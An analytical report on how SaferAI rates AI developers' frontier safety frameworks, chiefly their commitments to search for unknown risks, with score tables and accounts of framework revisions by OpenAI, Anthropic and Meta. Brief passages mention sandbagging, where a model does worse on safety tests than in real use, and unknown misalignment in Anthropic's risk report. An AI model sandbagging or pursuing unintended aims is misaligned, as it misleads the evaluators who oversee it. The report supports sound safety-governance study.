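Increasing this criterion's weight alone would do little to separate developers for now, because almost all of them score zero on it. If SaferAI doubled the weight to 40% of risk identification and reduced the other two parts to 30% each, Anthropic's overall score would fall by about 1.7 points and OpenAI's by about 2, so Anthropic would still be first.

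The weight affects how much a developer could gain by being the first to write a good clause on unknown risks. Microsoft scores 18% overall and zero on unknown risks. Full marks there would raise its overall score to 23% and move it past Google DeepMind and Meta into fourth place. OpenAI is so close behind Anthropic, in first place, that even 25% for unknown risks would bring it roughly level. For a company that already searches for unknown risks, describing those searches would be one of the easier ways to move up the ranking.

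### The peer ceiling

No company scores above 34% overall against criteria that SaferAI calls an aspirational benchmark. The criteria describe what stakeholders might expect from an industry with decades of experience in managing risk, so a score of 34% doesn't mean a framework is only a third as good as it could reasonably be. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in a field this young.

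They therefore calculate a second benchmark, the peer ceiling, by taking the highest mark that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion and combining these marks using the usual weights. The result is 51%, nearly three times the median score of 18%. A developer could in principle reach it by copying commitments that other companies have already made.

The peer ceiling helps rebut a developer's claim that nobody could be expected to make a certain commitment. It is less useful for judging whether the developer could keep it. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider to be at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Companies outside that group may be under less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes it easier to write ambitious commitments. Stelling and colleagues also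 say it is unclear whether practices that work for one company would work for another.

For unknown risks, the peer ceiling is Amazon's 10%, so a developer that copied the best commitment on every criterion would still score very low on searching for unlisted risks. Researchers have published methods for open-ended red teaming, but developers have generally not committed to using them in their frameworks. A lack of known methods is therefore a less convincing explanation here than for the low marks in risk analysis and evaluation, where Stelling and colleagues tentatively propose it.

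The peer ceiling for risk identification as a whole is 47%. If just one developer earned full marks for unknown risks, that ceiling would rise to about 65%, and the overall peer ceiling would rise by 4.5 points.

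## Scores for detecting new risks after release

Developers score slightly higher for promising to look for new risks after release than for promising to do so before it. No developer scores above 10% for the search before release, but Meta scores well on both post-release criteria and a few others get partial credit. The rest still score close to zero.

The table shows the marks that Stelling and colleagues list in their appendix.

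| Developer | Searching for new risks (3.2.4.1) | Using the findings in risk models (3.2.4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 75% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |

In their main text, Stelling and colleagues give lower marks for the search than elsewhere, 50% for Meta and 10% for xAI. The discussion below uses these lower marks because they fit the explanations better. The choice hardly affects the totals, since a 25-point difference on this criterion changes a developer's overall score by less than 0.2 points.

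### Meta's workshops

Meta's marks are based mainly on its threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat modelling as a systematic way to work out how various attackers might use AI to cause harm. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promises to hold "periodic threat modelling exercises" in addition to its assessments of known risks. It invites experts, including outsiders where relevant, to workshops to look for new catastrophic outcomes or new threat scenarios, meaning ways a model could cause such an outcome. If they find any, Meta designs new tests for them.

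The workshops could find both kinds of unlisted risk, because a new outcome may belong to a new domain and a new scenario may be a new route to a listed harm. SaferAI gave Meta 50% for this search because the details were sparse. Meta doesn't say how often the exercises take place or why it designed the process this way, and it warns that their "exact format may vary".

The missing frequency would be the easiest of these gaps to fix. "Periodic" could mean every month or every three years, so an outsider couldn't tell whether Meta had skipped an exercise. Justifying the design would take more work. Meta could, for example, describe what earlier workshops found or explain how it chooses experts for a danger that nobody has described yet.

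Meta gets a higher mark, 75%, for using what it finds. It allows for adding "entirely new risk domains" to its risk assessment, including in response to outside changes such as new threats. SaferAI also credits Meta's promise to design new tests, which gives the company a definite way to use a discovery in later decisions.

SaferAI mainly objects to the trigger for Meta's process, which it says starts only once a model could enable a whole threat scenario from beginning to end. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network. The attacker gets in, finds sensitive data, gains more privileges, moves between systems and takes the data out. A model that could do everything except the last step would not trigger the process, even though a human could easily do that step. SaferAI calls this a high bar that may miss harmful capabilities at lower levels.

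The trigger is even less suited to new risk domains, because it depends on a threat scenario that Meta has already written down, and Meta can't write one for a danger nobody has thought of.

But SaferAI overstates the problem when it says the process starts only in this way. Meta also promises periodic exercises, whether or not a model reaches the end-to-end trigger. If it expects a model to go significantly beyond current frontier capabilities, it promises an exercise in advance to help determine whether that model poses new risks. A surprising test result or an incident would be a more useful trigger, since either could be an early sign of an unlisted risk.

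Even with more detail, a workshop of this kind could easily overlook the sort of harm alleged in the chatbot suicide lawsuits, because threat modelling, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, starts with people who want to cause harm, and Meta looks only for catastrophic outcomes. Meta's 2026 framework adds loss of control to its list, but that risk was already well known, so the addition doesn't show that the workshops can discover unknown ones.

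### Partial credit for the others

Cohere's 50% is the hardest score to defend. SaferAI based it on Cohere's "continuous monitoring" of its security controls to identify risks. SaferAI acknowledged that this monitoring mostly concerns security vulnerabilities and may not reveal new risk domains, but thought it showed a willingness to detect new threats. Amazon also monitors security, and it promises to work with governments and outside experts to account for "evolving (and potentially new) threats". SaferAI gave Amazon only 10%, saying that its security monitoring was not a process for identifying novel risks.

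Cohere also writes that it focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", which is nearly the opposite of searching for unknown ones. Its mark should probably be much closer to Amazon's than to Meta's. SaferAI gave Cohere no credit for using Cohere's own findings, because it found no mechanism for this apart from incident response.

SaferAI gave G42 25% on each criterion, although it had helped G42 choose which risks to list. G42 reviews stored conversations for "unusual behaviors" that its real-time monitoring missed, which could reveal a danger nobody had listed. It also plans to consider near misses, at G42 or elsewhere in the industry, when it decides whether to monitor more capabilities. SaferAI liked this but wanted G42 to look for near misses actively rather than wait to notice them. It also wanted G42 to redo its existing risk models whenever it discovers a new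 risk, but G42 promises only to consider additions during its regular framework reviews.

xAI gets 10% for observing how people use its released models. It seems to be watching only for "risks such as the kind contemplated herein", that is, the kinds already in its framework. This could still turn up a new route to a listed harm, which counts under the criterion, so a little credit seems fair. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view in its November 2025 evidence sheet, noting that xAI had not designated a process specifically for identifying unknown risks.

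SaferAI gives Anthropic 0% for searching for new risks after release because it found that the company relied on threat modelling done in advance and had no process for discovering such risks. It gives Anthropic 10% for using findings. Anthropic says that it may add capability thresholds as its understanding evolves, and that it will include findings from partners and outside evaluators in its assessments when they are available, but SaferAI saw no firm commitment to a systematic process in either statement.

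SaferAI scores some relevant practices under risk culture instead of under the post-release search. For example, NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams about "early warning signs of risks", and xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. Engineers and other staff may well be among the first to notice a new danger, so a framework with a low mark for the post-release search may still include practices that could help to find new risks.

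### Is Meta the only developer with a commitment?

Stelling and colleagues summarise these results inconsistently. They say that nine of the twelve developers score 10% or below on each criterion, which leaves three above 10%. But they also say that no developer except Meta commits to looking for novel risks after release or to incorporating them into its risk models.

The count of three developers above 10% is right for both scores, provided xAI's search score in the appendix is corrected from 25% to the 10% given in the main text. Meta, G42 and Google DeepMind score above 10% for using findings. For the search, the appendix puts four developers above 10% (Meta, Cohere, G42 and xAI), and the correction removes xAI.

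The statement about Meta is too strong. The discrepancy may partly depend on what counts as a commitment, since a score of 25% can reflect signs of planning without a firm promise, and G42 does describe its reviews as something it plans to do. But this doesn't explain Cohere's 50%, which on SaferAI's scale means a structured approach with important gaps. If that score is right, Meta is not the only company with such a commitment.

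Google DeepMind's wording is also a problem for the claim. The Future of Life Institute quotes the company's promise to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" that could involve severe risks, and to update its approach as appropriate. A low mark is reasonable because the promise has no schedule or method, but it is still a commitment to look for other risks. A more accurate claim is that Meta is the only developer to get at least half marks on both criteria.

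Based on the marks in the main text, Meta gains almost 0.6 points more than Google DeepMind from the two criteria, which is over half of Meta's one-point lead in the overall ranking.

### Why the same workshops earn nothing before release

Meta scores 0% for the search before release, as it did in the Future of Life Institute's scoring sheet of July 2025. On SaferAI's scale, 0% means that the developer does not mention the subject. Stelling and colleagues say that no developer explicitly states an intent to discover unidentified categories of risk or routes to harm. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's workshops, which are explicitly meant to identify new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios. Stelling and colleagues also describe Meta elsewhere as best in class for recognising that frontier AI may introduce novel harms.

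Timing can't explain the difference. Meta describes the workshops as periodic and doesn't say they take place only after release. The exercise for models expected to go well beyond the frontier takes place in advance. SaferAI mentions release only in the title of its criterion for the post-release search, not in the checklist. A periodic workshop could therefore serve both purposes, and the Future of Life Institute lists Meta's workshops under risk identification.

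The method is a better explanation. SaferAI's pre-release criterion is about red teaming, and red teamers work with an actual model, which can behave in ways they didn't expect. Experts at a workshop may never use the model, in which case they can only find dangers that one of them imagines. This is a good reason not to treat a workshop as a full substitute for red teaming.

It doesn't justify a zero, however, because the first item on SaferAI's checklist doesn't require the search to involve testing a model. Stelling and colleagues say that suitable processes for addressing unknown risks could range from literature review to something more structured. A workshop with experts is surely at least as good as a literature review.

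SaferAI can't be denying Meta's workshops credit in its pre-release scoring to avoid rewarding the same work twice. It already credits Meta's threat modelling under risk modelling, where Meta's 41% is the highest score of any developer, and it credits the workshops again in its post-release scoring.

There is still a good case for scoring the two searches separately, because developers can learn things after release that they couldn't have known before. Stelling and colleagues point out that attackers may find new techniques, and that people may build better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks. Either can increase the risk even if the model stays the same. G42's review of stored conversations uses this kind of evidence. Meta promises to update its framework based on how its released models behave, but it doesn't say in its description of the workshops whether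 the experts will see that evidence. By this standard, Meta's score of 50% for its post-release search looks a little generous, and its 0% for the pre-release search looks too harsh.

A fairer mark for Meta's internal search before release would be between 10% and 25%. Amazon got 10% just for recognising that red teamers can make unexpected discoveries, while Meta promises an actual exercise. More than 25% would be too high, because Meta promises the exercise only for models it expects to be exceptionally capable and says little about the time or resources involved.

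At 25%, Meta's overall score would rise by about 0.9 points, leaving it in fourth place behind G42. But the peer ceiling for unknown risks would roughly double, from 10% to 20.5%.

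## How revised frameworks have changed the scores

SaferAI's marks for Meta and the other developers apply to one version of each framework, and developers revise their frameworks often. METR lists plans for periodic updates as a common element of the frameworks. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

A developer's score can change because its revised framework adds or removes a commitment to look for unlisted risks. It can also change because the rater has new criteria, accepts different evidence or judges the same passage differently, and SaferAI's scores have changed for these reasons too.

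### OpenAI's dropped workstream

OpenAI promised in its first framework to look for unlisted risks, but dropped the promise from its second. The first, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of its five key elements. OpenAI said it would keep running a process to identify, analyse and track "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk". OpenAI listed four risk categories (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy) and called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive".

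OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for looking for unlisted risks. If the team found a new category of risk, it had to make a case for adding the category to the framework, including the evidence for and against. That case would go into a monthly report to the board, the company's leaders and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across OpenAI. The panel would assess the case, the leaders would decide, and the board could overrule them. The team could ask for a faster decision if a severe risk was developing rapidly.

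OpenAI gave much less detail about how the team would find unlisted risks. It promised to follow research and monitor misuse of its released models, but not to probe new models for unexpected abilities. It didn't say how many people would work on the search or what they would need to know. Its sample scorecard rates unknown unknowns "low" both before and after safeguards. OpenAI sketched sample tests for each of the four listed categories but none for unknown unknowns.

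The workstream was also meant for new categories of risk, not new routes to a listed harm. OpenAI made some provision for new routes elsewhere. In one of the beta's example scenarios, the team discovers a much more effective way to prompt a model, forecasts that cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months, and asks for a fast decision.

The workstream led to at least one concrete activity, a public contest in which OpenAI asked for "unique, but still plausible, risk areas". The ten best entries would each earn $25,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI also used the contest to recruit staff. Aleksander Madry of OpenAI also told the US Senate about the process, which he said would let the company "rapidly detect new risks as they emerge".

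The workstream had gone by April 2025, when OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, replaced the beta.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How complete the list is | "Almost certainly not exhaustive" | "A limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm |
| How new categories come to light | A dedicated workstream | A "holistic risk assessment", with reviews of the list periodically or after significant new information |
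| Who looks for them | The Preparedness team | No particular team |
| Regular review | Monthly report | Review of the whole framework at least once a year |
| Test for listing a category | A case with evidence for and against | Five criteria, such as "measurable" and "net new" |

The closest thing to a replacement is a set of five "research categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet fully track. One is sandbagging, when a model does worse on safety tests than it would in real use. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for these categories. Sandbagging doesn't appear in the beta, so OpenAI evidently kept adding concerns after 2023. But OpenAI has already identified all of these risks, and it doesn't explain how it would notice new ones. The five criteria only sort risks that somebody has already proposed.

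OpenAI ended the new version with a log of twelve key changes. There it explained why it was giving less priority to safety drills, but it didn't mention the workstream, even though this had been one of the framework's five key elements.

The closest OpenAI comes to an explanation is general. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which announced the revision, promises "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that a year of research and deployment had made it clearer how to prioritise categories of risk. This is a good reason to build thresholds and tests for fewer risks, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for others, since a company can only rank the risks it knows about.

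Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments seem to have weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that unless developers log their changes and give reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible adjustment or a step back from a commitment. OpenAI published a change log, but it is incomplete, so outsiders still can't tell.

OpenAI would probably have scored higher if it had kept the workstream, though the difference would have been small. The beta roughly satisfies the first item on SaferAI's checklist for an internal search, a commitment to a dedicated process, but it doesn't tie the process to a model's release and has almost nothing on resources or expertise. A mark of 25% would be reasonable, and would have added about 0.9 points to OpenAI's overall score and given it the highest mark of the twelve developers for unknown risks.

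But such a mark would be hard to reconcile with SaferAI's 0% for Meta. Neither OpenAI's workstream nor Meta's workshops required anyone to test a model, so if one deserves credit before release, the other does too. Keeping the workstream would probably have helped OpenAI on the post-release criteria too. OpenAI currently gets 10% on each of those, and the promise in the beta to watch for misuse that might reveal "emerging or understudied threats" would merit a higher score.

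### Scores that moved without a revision

The beta was in force when SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, and the second version was in force for the July 2025 round. Comparing the two rounds doesn't show how the deletion affected OpenAI's score, because SaferAI changed its scale, its criteria and the evidence it accepts between rounds. No separate grade for the search for unlisted risks is available from the 2024 round.

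Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5 (44%) in October 2024 to 35% in July 2025. Anthropic (2026) lists a new version of its policy dated 15 October 2024 and two smaller updates in spring 2025, so the fall could reflect the new text, the new criteria, the narrower evidence or all of these. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place in the July 2025 ratings, three months after dropping the workstream.

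The table gives SaferAI's July 2025 scores. The overall scores cover everything SaferAI rated, and the other scores come from the risk identification scoring sheet that the Future of Life Institute published.

| Developer | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% | 0% | 41% | 28% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 3% | 36% | 27% | 33% |
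| Meta | 13% | 0% | 69% | 33% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 18% | 0% | 25% | 17% | 20% |
| xAI | 13% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

OpenAI's 3% for unknown risks came from two marks of 10%. SaferAI gave it one for the expertise of its internal team and the other for the resources, time and access it gave third parties. The first counted for 30% of the internal search and the second for 33% of the third-party search:

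0.7 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.33 × 10 = 3.1

In the later study of twelve developers, OpenAI's score fell from 3% to 0%. OpenAI had not revised its framework in the meantime, so the drop must come from a change in SaferAI's criteria or judgement. The likelier cause is that the new checklists require a commitment to a dedicated search, which OpenAI no longer makes.

OpenAI's other scores for risk identification changed much more, again with no change to the framework. Its score for known risks rose from 30% to 63%, and its score for risk modelling fell from 36% to 18%. Together these changes raised its risk identification score from 27% to 32%, which moved it past Meta into first place.

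SaferAI changed its criteria between rounds, so a change of a few points is weak evidence that a framework has improved or got worse. Even a large change on one criterion may come more from SaferAI's revisions than from changes the developer made. Anthropic's and Meta's scores of 0% for unknown risks are more reliable, because they were the same under both sets of criteria.

SaferAI could separate the two effects by scoring old frameworks against its current criteria. A score for OpenAI's 2023 beta could then be compared directly with the 0% for the 2025 version. Scoring old frameworks this way would be especially useful for the post-release criteria, which have no marks in the July 2025 sheet because it stops at risk identification.

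### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

SaferAI's scores for the 2026 frameworks on the unknown-risks and post-release criteria are not available. The frameworks themselves show what the companies now promise, and Anthropic's promises have changed a great deal.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also moves much of the detail into Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months.

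Each Risk Report must set out "our criteria for determining which catastrophic risks" Anthropic assesses. The company also promises to describe how it identifies those risks, so a Risk Report should mention any open-ended search it runs. But Anthropic could keep both promises without such a search, by explaining how it chose from a list of well-known dangers. The new requirement is closer to SaferAI's criterion on justifying the exclusion of known risks than to its criterion on unknown risks.

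The main text of version 3.4 does not include Anthropic's earlier promise to make a "compelling case" that it was not overlooking a serious threat model. That promise had limits, but it required the company to argue that nothing important was missing. Anthropic now has the easier task of explaining its selection of threat models.

Some of Anthropic's other plans could reveal unlisted risks. For the most advanced kind of chemical and biological weapons work, it will "identify the most concerning specific threat pathways", which could include new routes to a listed harm. It also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by staff and models. Staff will assess its Claude models' behavioural patterns too. This work is broad enough to turn up something unexpected, but Anthropic presents it as a safeguard for when AI can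 automate research rather than a way to extend its list.

The policy has detailed rules for outside review of Risk Reports. A reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic continuing to work with it. It can publish its criticisms, as long as it protects confidential information. These guarantees are stronger than those SaferAI requires for third parties who search for unknown risks. However, the reviewers assess a written report. An experienced reviewer might notice a missing threat model this way, but would not discover a new ability of the AI model.

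Outside review is required in only two cases. One is when a report covers models that have reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and has had important information removed from its public version. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, asks for a review.

SaferAI's criterion also calls for a search before release, but regular Risk Reports mainly cover models that are already public. Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its policy doesn't require that analysis to include an open-ended search.

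The new structure also makes SaferAI's framework-only rule more restrictive. If a Risk Report described a thorough search for unlisted risks, Anthropic would get no credit for the details unless it copied them into the policy. Under version 2.2, SaferAI could expect to find most of Anthropic's commitments in one document.

### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI now has two frameworks as well. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, and it still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

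In the new document, OpenAI says it has "a variety of structured processes to identify systemic risks" but doesn't describe them individually. Instead, it repeats almost word for word the passage on holistic risk assessment from the 2025 Preparedness Framework, and adds the European Commission to the bodies whose feedback it may consider. Its account of how it identifies risks doesn't bring back the workstream or the phrase "unknown unknowns".

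OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also begins with "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". A company can foresee only the risks that somebody has already thought of, so this definition gives OpenAI little reason to search for others.

But the new framework sets a much lower bar for severity. The Preparedness Framework covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The new one includes any risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so more dangers could qualify for the list if OpenAI found them. Harms that build up one user at a time, like those alleged in the chatbot suicide lawsuits, still fit poorly with a test based on a single incident.

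The wording on what happens after release is more promising. OpenAI says its risk assessments may draw on monitoring of released models, lessons from other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents. It may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, which cover far more situations than any team could test in advance. After investigating an incident, OpenAI takes steps to address the root causes.

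SaferAI looks for a promise to revise the risk models or the list of risks, and OpenAI does not make one. After an unexpected incident, OpenAI could fix the product and close the case. It says only that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed" to record what it learned.

OpenAI has two frameworks that cover different risks. The 2026 document lists harmful manipulation, although the company says its approach is still exploratory. The Preparedness Framework explicitly excludes persuasion. SaferAI scores one framework per company, so its choice of framework could change OpenAI's scores even if OpenAI changed nothing.

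Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattack. Here too, someone who read only the policy could conclude that Anthropic had stopped tracking a risk it still lists elsewhere.

The risks that Meta and Google DeepMind have added to their lists should help their scores on SaferAI's criterion for known risks. But the additions are not evidence of a better search for unlisted risks, because both dangers were already well known.

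### What the new laws prompted

The companies say they wrote new documents because of the law. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework describes how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", and names California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic says it published its compliance framework because the Californian law requires one. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will deal with legal requirements that go beyond the policy "through separate documents", so that the policy can focus on the catastrophic risks Anthropic considers most important.

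Some of OpenAI's wording clearly follows the EU code. The four risks in its new framework are the four that the code requires every signatory to address. OpenAI also says that its assessments use "model-independent information", such as literature reviews and market analyses, and this phrase is the title of a measure in the code. The code's clearest effect on the list of risks is the inclusion of harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion, a related risk, from its framework in 2025 because it didn't meet the company's criteria. Harmful manipulation appeared a year later in a document written for regulators.

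There is much less evidence that the laws prompted a search for unlisted risks. The EU code also calls for a wider list of possible risks, but in its section on risk identification, OpenAI doesn't name any other risk it considered or explain why it settled on these four. It may have done so in private, since its public document only summarizes the full framework that the code requires. The AI Office may therefore be able to see a process that SaferAI can't score.

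The growing similarity between developers' lists doesn't prove that the laws caused it either, because developers also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria for listing a risk, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Lawmakers have borrowed from the developers in turn. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian law, the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. If the early frameworks concentrated on a few named dangers, it isn't surprising that laws based on them do much the same.

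Having two documents may make it easier for OpenAI to promise an open-ended search. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets the Californian law, and describes the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go further. It could probably restore its 2023 workstream in the Preparedness Framework with less risk of a fine than if it had only one framework, and SaferAI could give it credit for that.

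## Whether low scores mean that developers are not searching

SaferAI's July 2025 ratings scored AI companies' frameworks, and a company can do things that its framework doesn't mention. A developer that scores 0% for unknown risks has not promised to look for unlisted risks, but it may still be looking for them. When the ratings came out, Semafor told readers that AI companies were "nowhere near having strong risk management practices", which the ratings alone don't show.

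How much we can infer from a missing promise depends on how often developers that do search leave it out of their frameworks. Suppose we start out thinking that a developer is as likely to search as not, and that developers that don't search never promise to. If 70% of the developers that search also promise it, a framework without the promise should lower our estimate from 50% to about 23%:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.23

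If 10% of them promise it, our estimate should fall only to about 47%. These percentages are invented, but the real situation is probably closer to the second case. Developers have legal reasons to leave the promise out, and at least two that score 0% have done some open-ended testing.

### Testing that the frameworks don't promise

One of the two is OpenAI. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) puts the "discovery of novel risks" first in its list of what red teaming is good for. It also discusses how to choose outside testers and how much access to give them, both of which matter for SaferAI's checklists.

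OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, is an example of the practice. Between March and June 2024, OpenAI asked more than 100 outside testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack its safeguards. They worked with versions at different stages of training and with different safeguards. On rare occasions, the model began imitating the user's voice without being asked. A fraudster might find that ability useful, and none of the four risk categories in OpenAI's framework at the time obviously covered it.

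However, OpenAI's first framework, which included a workstream on unknown risks, was still in force when GPT-4o was tested. Those tests therefore can't show whether OpenAI kept searching after it dropped that promise in April 2025. A contest it launched that summer is better evidence. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for "novel" vulnerabilities in two new open-weight models, according to *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* (Weedon, 2025). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the contestants had better access than most outside testers get. But the models were already public, so no discovery could delay their release. A new vulnerability may also be only a new way to get a familiar kind of harmful answer.

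Anthropic also scores 0%, and its search is narrower. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. This list of risks is not exhaustive, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report.

Anthropic does, though, consider what it may have missed within the first of these. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic treats the misalignment it knows about separately from any it has not found. It considers "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" very unlikely, partly because of an alignment assessment of the models and its experience with earlier ones. Looking for unknown misalignment is at least part of what SaferAI wants, because it could reveal new routes to a listed harm. It is less likely to reveal a new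 domain, such as harm to users' mental health.

One of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is titled "Threat modeling is sufficient" and takes up about two pages. It seems close to the "compelling case" that Anthropic used to promise in its policy, so the company still makes this kind of argument for at least one domain.

Outsiders know less about Google DeepMind's testing. The Future of Life Institute considers the company's model cards slightly less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, though far ahead of most other companies'.

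The Index has a separate area, called risk assessment, for tests that companies have actually carried out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get a C+ there, but the grade is weak evidence of an open-ended search. The area has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- methods for drawing those capabilities out
- trials of how much a model helps people do harm
- independent review of safety tests
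- testing by outsiders before release
- rewards for people who report safety problems

A company could do well on all six indicators while testing only for dangers it had already listed, although outside testers and reward hunters may well find something unexpected. One of the Index's reviewers complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said there was no discussion of how companies choose risks.

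### A route that Anthropic missed

Anthropic overlooked a route to a listed harm in its first *Risk Report* (February 2026). Contractors who give the company feedback on its models' answers held 133 million conversations without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic has since acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Even so, it has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

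This case is mixed evidence about Anthropic's practice. The company recognised the missing route, published the mistake and revised its assessment, which is roughly what SaferAI wants developers to do with new findings. But the gap was still open when Anthropic published the original assessment, and the company learned of another failure on the same platforms only from an outside tip in April 2026.

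More open-ended red teaming would probably not have helped, because the problem was that some people could use the model without the usual filters, not that the model had an unexpected ability. A complete list of the places where people had unfiltered access would have been more useful. SaferAI's unknown-risks criterion doesn't require one, so a developer could earn full marks and still make the same mistake. Anthropic concluded that there was now a greater chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

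### What a written promise adds

Stelling and colleagues accept that their method may underrate a developer that does more than it documents, but respond that they chose practices developers ought to document publicly. They conclude, more modestly than Semafor, that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

Their best argument is that a company can stop a practice it never publicly promised without anyone outside noticing. The only reason outsiders know that OpenAI dropped its workstream on unknown risks is that the workstream had appeared in its published framework, rather than just in an internal memo.

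Auditors can also check whether a company has kept a written promise. G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic made a similar commitment in the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, but limited the reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor working within that limit could check whether a promised search had taken place, but would have no reason to ask about one the company never promised.

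Other outside reviewers can look beyond the framework, but they often depend on the company for access and permission to publish. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company's unpublished practice can therefore be worse than its public account, as well as better.

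METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better access, and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Both reviews concern dangers that Anthropic already tracks. A company might be even more reluctant to publish details of a newly discovered danger, since these could also help people who want to cause harm. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored commits the developer to letting outsiders write evaluation reports without interference.

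SaferAI's defence is weaker on verification. A framework that promises a search is not direct evidence that the search took place. A system card that names the testers and reports how long they worked and what they found is better evidence, though it doesn't show whether the developer will search again next year. Ideally, developers would publish both, so that outsiders could compare each new system card with the promise.

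### When a developer breaks its promise

SaferAI can also overrate a developer that promises more than it does. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

xAI's framework was still a draft at the time, which makes the example slightly less damning. But when xAI published the final version in August, it had removed the specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds.

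SaferAI gives xAI 75% for its commitment to keep the public informed about risks, tied with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft for the highest score on that criterion. The score is consistent with SaferAI's rules because it rates what xAI says it will do, but it would badly mislead a reader who wanted to know whether xAI actually publishes its safety results.

Other assessments also suggest that companies don't always keep their promises. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) describes the implementation of frameworks as "mixed". The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this mainly on the contrast between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how their companies behave commercially and towards legislation. That contrast doesn't show that a company broke a specific clause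 in its framework.

Outsiders can't tell a skipped search from one that found nothing and went unreported, whereas anyone can see on release day that a model card is missing. SaferAI's unknown-risks checklists don't require a developer to publish evidence that each search took place. Adding that requirement would make it much easier to detect when a developer breaks a promise to search.

### Why other raters prefer Google DeepMind to Meta

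If SaferAI's scores measured what developers do in practice, we would expect them to roughly match ratings that use more evidence. They don't match for Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | 20% | 21% | Frameworks |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% | Public information on what companies do |
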